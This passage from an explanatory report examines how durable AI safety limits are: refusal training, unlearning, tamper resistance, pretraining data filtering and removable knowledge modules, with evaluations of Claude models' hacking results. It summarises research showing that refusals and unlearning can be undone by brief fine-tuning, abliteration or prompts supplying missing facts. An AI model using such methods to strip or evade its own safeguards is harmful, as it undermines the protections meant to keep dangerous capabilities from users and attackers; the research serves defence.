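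The true number of fixes is probably higher. Garrity (2026) noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that the ledger showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had updated the ledger only occasionally, in batches, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The ledger also appears to leave out what partners fix in their own products. Even 421 fixes would have been under 2% of the 26,153 findings at that time.

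Some unfixed findings are not dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had checked 34 by early November. Of these, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. But checking false alarms takes volunteers' time away from serious flaws. In October, Anthropic said it was also short of people to check findings, and launched a scanner that maintainers can run when they are ready to deal with the results.

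A published fix can also help attackers until users install it, because it reveals the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so keeping Mythos restricted for longer wouldn't prevent such attacks. Software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix in their code and delivering it to users.

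## Do limits built in during training last longer?

When an attacker runs a copied model on private computers, the only limits that come with it are those in its weights. Developers can add these limits at two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In later training, often called fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the resulting weights using far fewer examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or decline certain requests.

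Limits trained into a model after pretraining have mostly proved shallow. Keeping dangerous text out of the pretraining data works better for specific facts, but it may do little to limit hacking ability, and mistakes take much longer to correct.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer trains a model to refuse by giving it many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Each example changes the weights slightly, making the model more likely to refuse similar requests. The knowledge needed for a full answer stays in the weights, as it does with a gate.

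Further training can weaken refusals by accident because it changes the model's weights. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. After training on school maths problems, the model still refused 97.8% of harmful requests. When it was trained with the same settings on Alpaca instead, a general collection of instructions and answers, it refused only 49.6%. Alpaca's varied requests look more like harmful ones than maths problems do, which may be why it did more damage.

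According to *TamperBench* (2026), a few harmful examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models from four families with their predecessors, running each on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). Refusals were not consistently harder to remove from the newer models.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

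Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on one subject while doing as well as before on everything else. RMU, a common method, pushes the model's activations towards random values when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

Researchers often test built-in limits on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on 60 samples of relevant text raised the score to 63%.

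The knowledge probably came back so easily because the models had kept most of it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes that models learn to suppress the knowledge instead of losing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes stronger evidence. Researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by training models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology couldn't relearn it from ten texts about other subjects.

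### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers try to protect these limits during training by altering the model as an attacker would, then adjusting its weights so that the same kind of alteration has less effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and reported that it was the first to withstand the demanding attacks in the paper's tests.

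Other researchers soon got past TAR. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they found that TAR struggled to resist further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Deep Ignorance* adds that the best methods of this type had withstood training on only dozens or hundreds of examples. The title of the 2026 paper *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* suggests that such defences are still easy to defeat.

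*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows some progress. After training on the 60 samples, a protected version of its unlearned model scored 36%, compared with 63% for the unprotected one. But 60 samples is a small attack, and someone who can train on 60 can usually train on many more.

Developers rarely publish such tests of their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to make it harmful through further training before releasing it. OpenAI described that work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

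### Keeping dangerous text out of pretraining

If a developer removes dangerous text before pretraining, the model is never trained on it, so an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this idea. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, began with 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and had a language model list their key terms. They then discarded any training document that contained at least two of these terms.

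This strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a final stage that used more specialised text. A weaker version sent the suspicious documents in the final stage to a classifier, which let about half of them back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

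A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading, although standard tests could miss some side effects of removing so much text.

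The team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted learning this material throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring back any of the missing knowledge.

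O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their own attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power would not stop anyone for long. They think the need for good data might. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, even though the material is fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. It is still unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

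The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding documents that a language model had rewritten to get the biology wrong. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

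Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. Models with both defences did poorly on the questions even when they were given the answer. But harmless further training quickly undid circuit breaking when it was used alone, and no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the facts.

How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper gets less uplift from a model that can read it. But a novice may have the paper and not understand it, and a model that explains it and connects it with others could still help a great deal.

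The problem may grow as models improve. In a later online post, O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models become more capable, and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. A model that reasons better can do more with a few supplied papers, and may work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data.

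### Removing less text

Filters that remove whole documents also remove a lot of harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, 56% of the documents it flags are harmless.

Anthropic tried a more selective filter in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on the WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Because guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that remained was

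(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 67%

The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop in its other abilities. The effect was modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. Chen and colleagues left further training to future work. When they added the classifier that had scored best on invented examples as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than an unfiltered one, possibly because real documents differ from invented ones.

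Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. If a restaurant review includes a recipe for apple cake, a document filter must keep or remove the whole review, while a token filter can remove only the recipe. They tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was 1/30.

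They then trained the models further on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as one that had gone through unlearning with RMU. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over the other defences it tested. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and methods, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a frontier model.

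A developer may also want the model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of inventing an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

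Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is compatible with O'Brien's warning because the two concern different abilities. As a filtered model gets larger, it may fall further behind unfiltered models in what it can recall, while getting better at using information a person gives it.

### Putting knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge no matter who uses it, so the developer would have to train a second model to serve users such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper solution called GRAM, which adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. For example, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about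 virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of modules. To get the same result by filtering, a developer would have to train each version separately. To measure what remained of a subject, they used a compute ratio:

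CR = s / S

- S is the number of steps in an ordinary model's full training.
- s is the number of steps after which that ordinary model predicts text on the subject as well as the restricted model does.

If ordinary training takes 10,000 steps and the restricted model is only as good as the ordinary model was after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio can stay well above zero even if the restricted model has learned nothing about virology, because knowing English is enough to predict much of a virology paper.

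In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, as could easily happen with web text. The ratio for the removed subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. With GRAM, unlabelled virology text still tends to update the virology module, whereas a filter lets it through.

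An attacker with about 0.5 million tokens of relevant text recovered little more knowledge from GRAM than from a filtered model, but mostly reversed unlearning. This small attack used about a 600th as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to restore part of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tested a related method more severely, on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as with a strict filter, while 13 million were enough after unlearning. Their method slowed the model's learning of other subjects by 6%.

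The GRAM tests used small models and measured how well they predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude products and may never do so. Switching a module off also doesn't protect it from theft, and a thief who steals the rest of the weights will get the module too if the company stores them together.

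### Does filtering work for hacking?

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of the training documents. It has worked less well for propensities, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. Hacking is a third case because some of it depends on specific facts, such as how a known attack works, but much of it is the ability to read code, notice a mistake and keep trying until something works. Programmers need the same skills to fix bugs, so a filter that removed all the text that teaches those skills would also remove most of the text that makes the model good at programming.

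Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skills during training. The company said it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, ITPro reports. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although it was more capable overall. This may mean that the effort worked, but we can't tell without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way for comparison.

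Claude Opus 5, released in July, is a better test of what happens when a developer simply leaves hacking exercises out. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards off, it did much better than Opus 4.8 anyway:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model triggered at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
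| Complete takeovers of those programs | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a full exploit in a Firefox test | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was worse at exploiting them. The UK institute found the two about equally good at attacking simulated company networks, and Opus 5 completed one of these attacks in eight of ten attempts.

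SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit results as the intended effect of not training it on offensive tasks. That may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking either, so some of the gap may reflect how good each model is at long, difficult programming tasks. In September, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. Whatever the cause of the gap, a model that writes 99 complete exploits without special training still needs other limits, such as the gate Anthropic gave it.

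The GRAM experiment removed knowledge of cybersecurity research papers but left general programming in the shared weights. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still find flaws in code. They acknowledge that some abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them.

Filtering therefore looks much more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer could still make a novice's attack harder by removing material such as collections of working malware. But software contains flaws that no training document describes, and a model that programs well enough can find some of them.

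### How the two kinds of limit compare

Refusal training and filtering behave so differently that the table treats them separately:

| | Classifier gate | Refusal training or unlearning | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompts | Good, but skilled attackers get some answers within hours or days | Weaker, because the knowledge is still there | Good, unless the prompt supplies the missing facts |
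| Resistance to further training | The gate keeps running as long as the company hosts the model | Poor, as ten to 60 examples have undone some methods | Much better, with substantial resistance to about 300 million tokens |
| Protection after theft | None | Little, because the thief can train the model further | Some, until the thief supplies facts or enough training data |
| Precision | Judges each request, but stops some harmless ones | Can cause needless refusals or damage related skills | Removes knowledge for everyone, along with harmless text |
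| Cost | Extra computing for every request | Fairly low, as it starts from a finished model | Under 1% extra computing in one test, but only when training a new model |
| Speed of repair | Days or weeks | Probably weeks, as it requires new weights | Usually not until the next model |
| Access for vetted users | Easy to allow | Requires a separate version of the model | Requires a second model, removable modules or supplied documents |

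The entries come from separate experiments with different models, attackers and measures of success, and none compared a gate with filtering on the same model. The gate results come from frontier models that hundreds of people attacked through prompts, while the largest filtering result here comes from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a chatbot. We therefore can't conclude that 300 million tokens of further training is a harder obstacle than 100 hours of work on a jailbreak.

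A direct comparison would need two large models that are identical except that one was trained on filtered data. Testers would add deployment-time limits only to the unfiltered model, then give equally skilled teams the same amount of time to get the same dangerous answers from each. They would also have to count how many legitimate questions each model failed to answer. This would be expensive because someone would have to pretrain a frontier model twice.

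### Using both together

A company that runs its own model can use both a gate and a filtered model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate stops 95% of 1,000 dangerous questions and that the filtered model can answer only 20% of such questions correctly. Of the 50 questions that get past the gate, the filtered model would answer ten correctly, while an unfiltered model might answer all 50. This assumes that the questions the gate misses are no easier for the filtered model than the rest.

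The two limits can also cover each other's main weakness. Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing facts, but a gate like Fable's can check a dangerous paper that the attacker uploads. If the attacker gets past the gate with a short, disguised question, the filtered model may not have the answer. If the model is stolen, the thief can run it without the gate, so only the filtering still limits it.

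The combination could also help vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. This would be simpler than training a second model, and the company could cut off a user's access at any time. A database supplies facts better than skills, so this approach would probably help virologists more than people who test computer systems.

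It is hard to know how widely companies already combine the two. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content for a new language model and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big AI companies could certainly filter their data but were "incredibly secretive" about it. Anthropic mentions in the system card for Opus 5 that it used classification to filter the training data, but doesn't specify which subjects it removed, if any.
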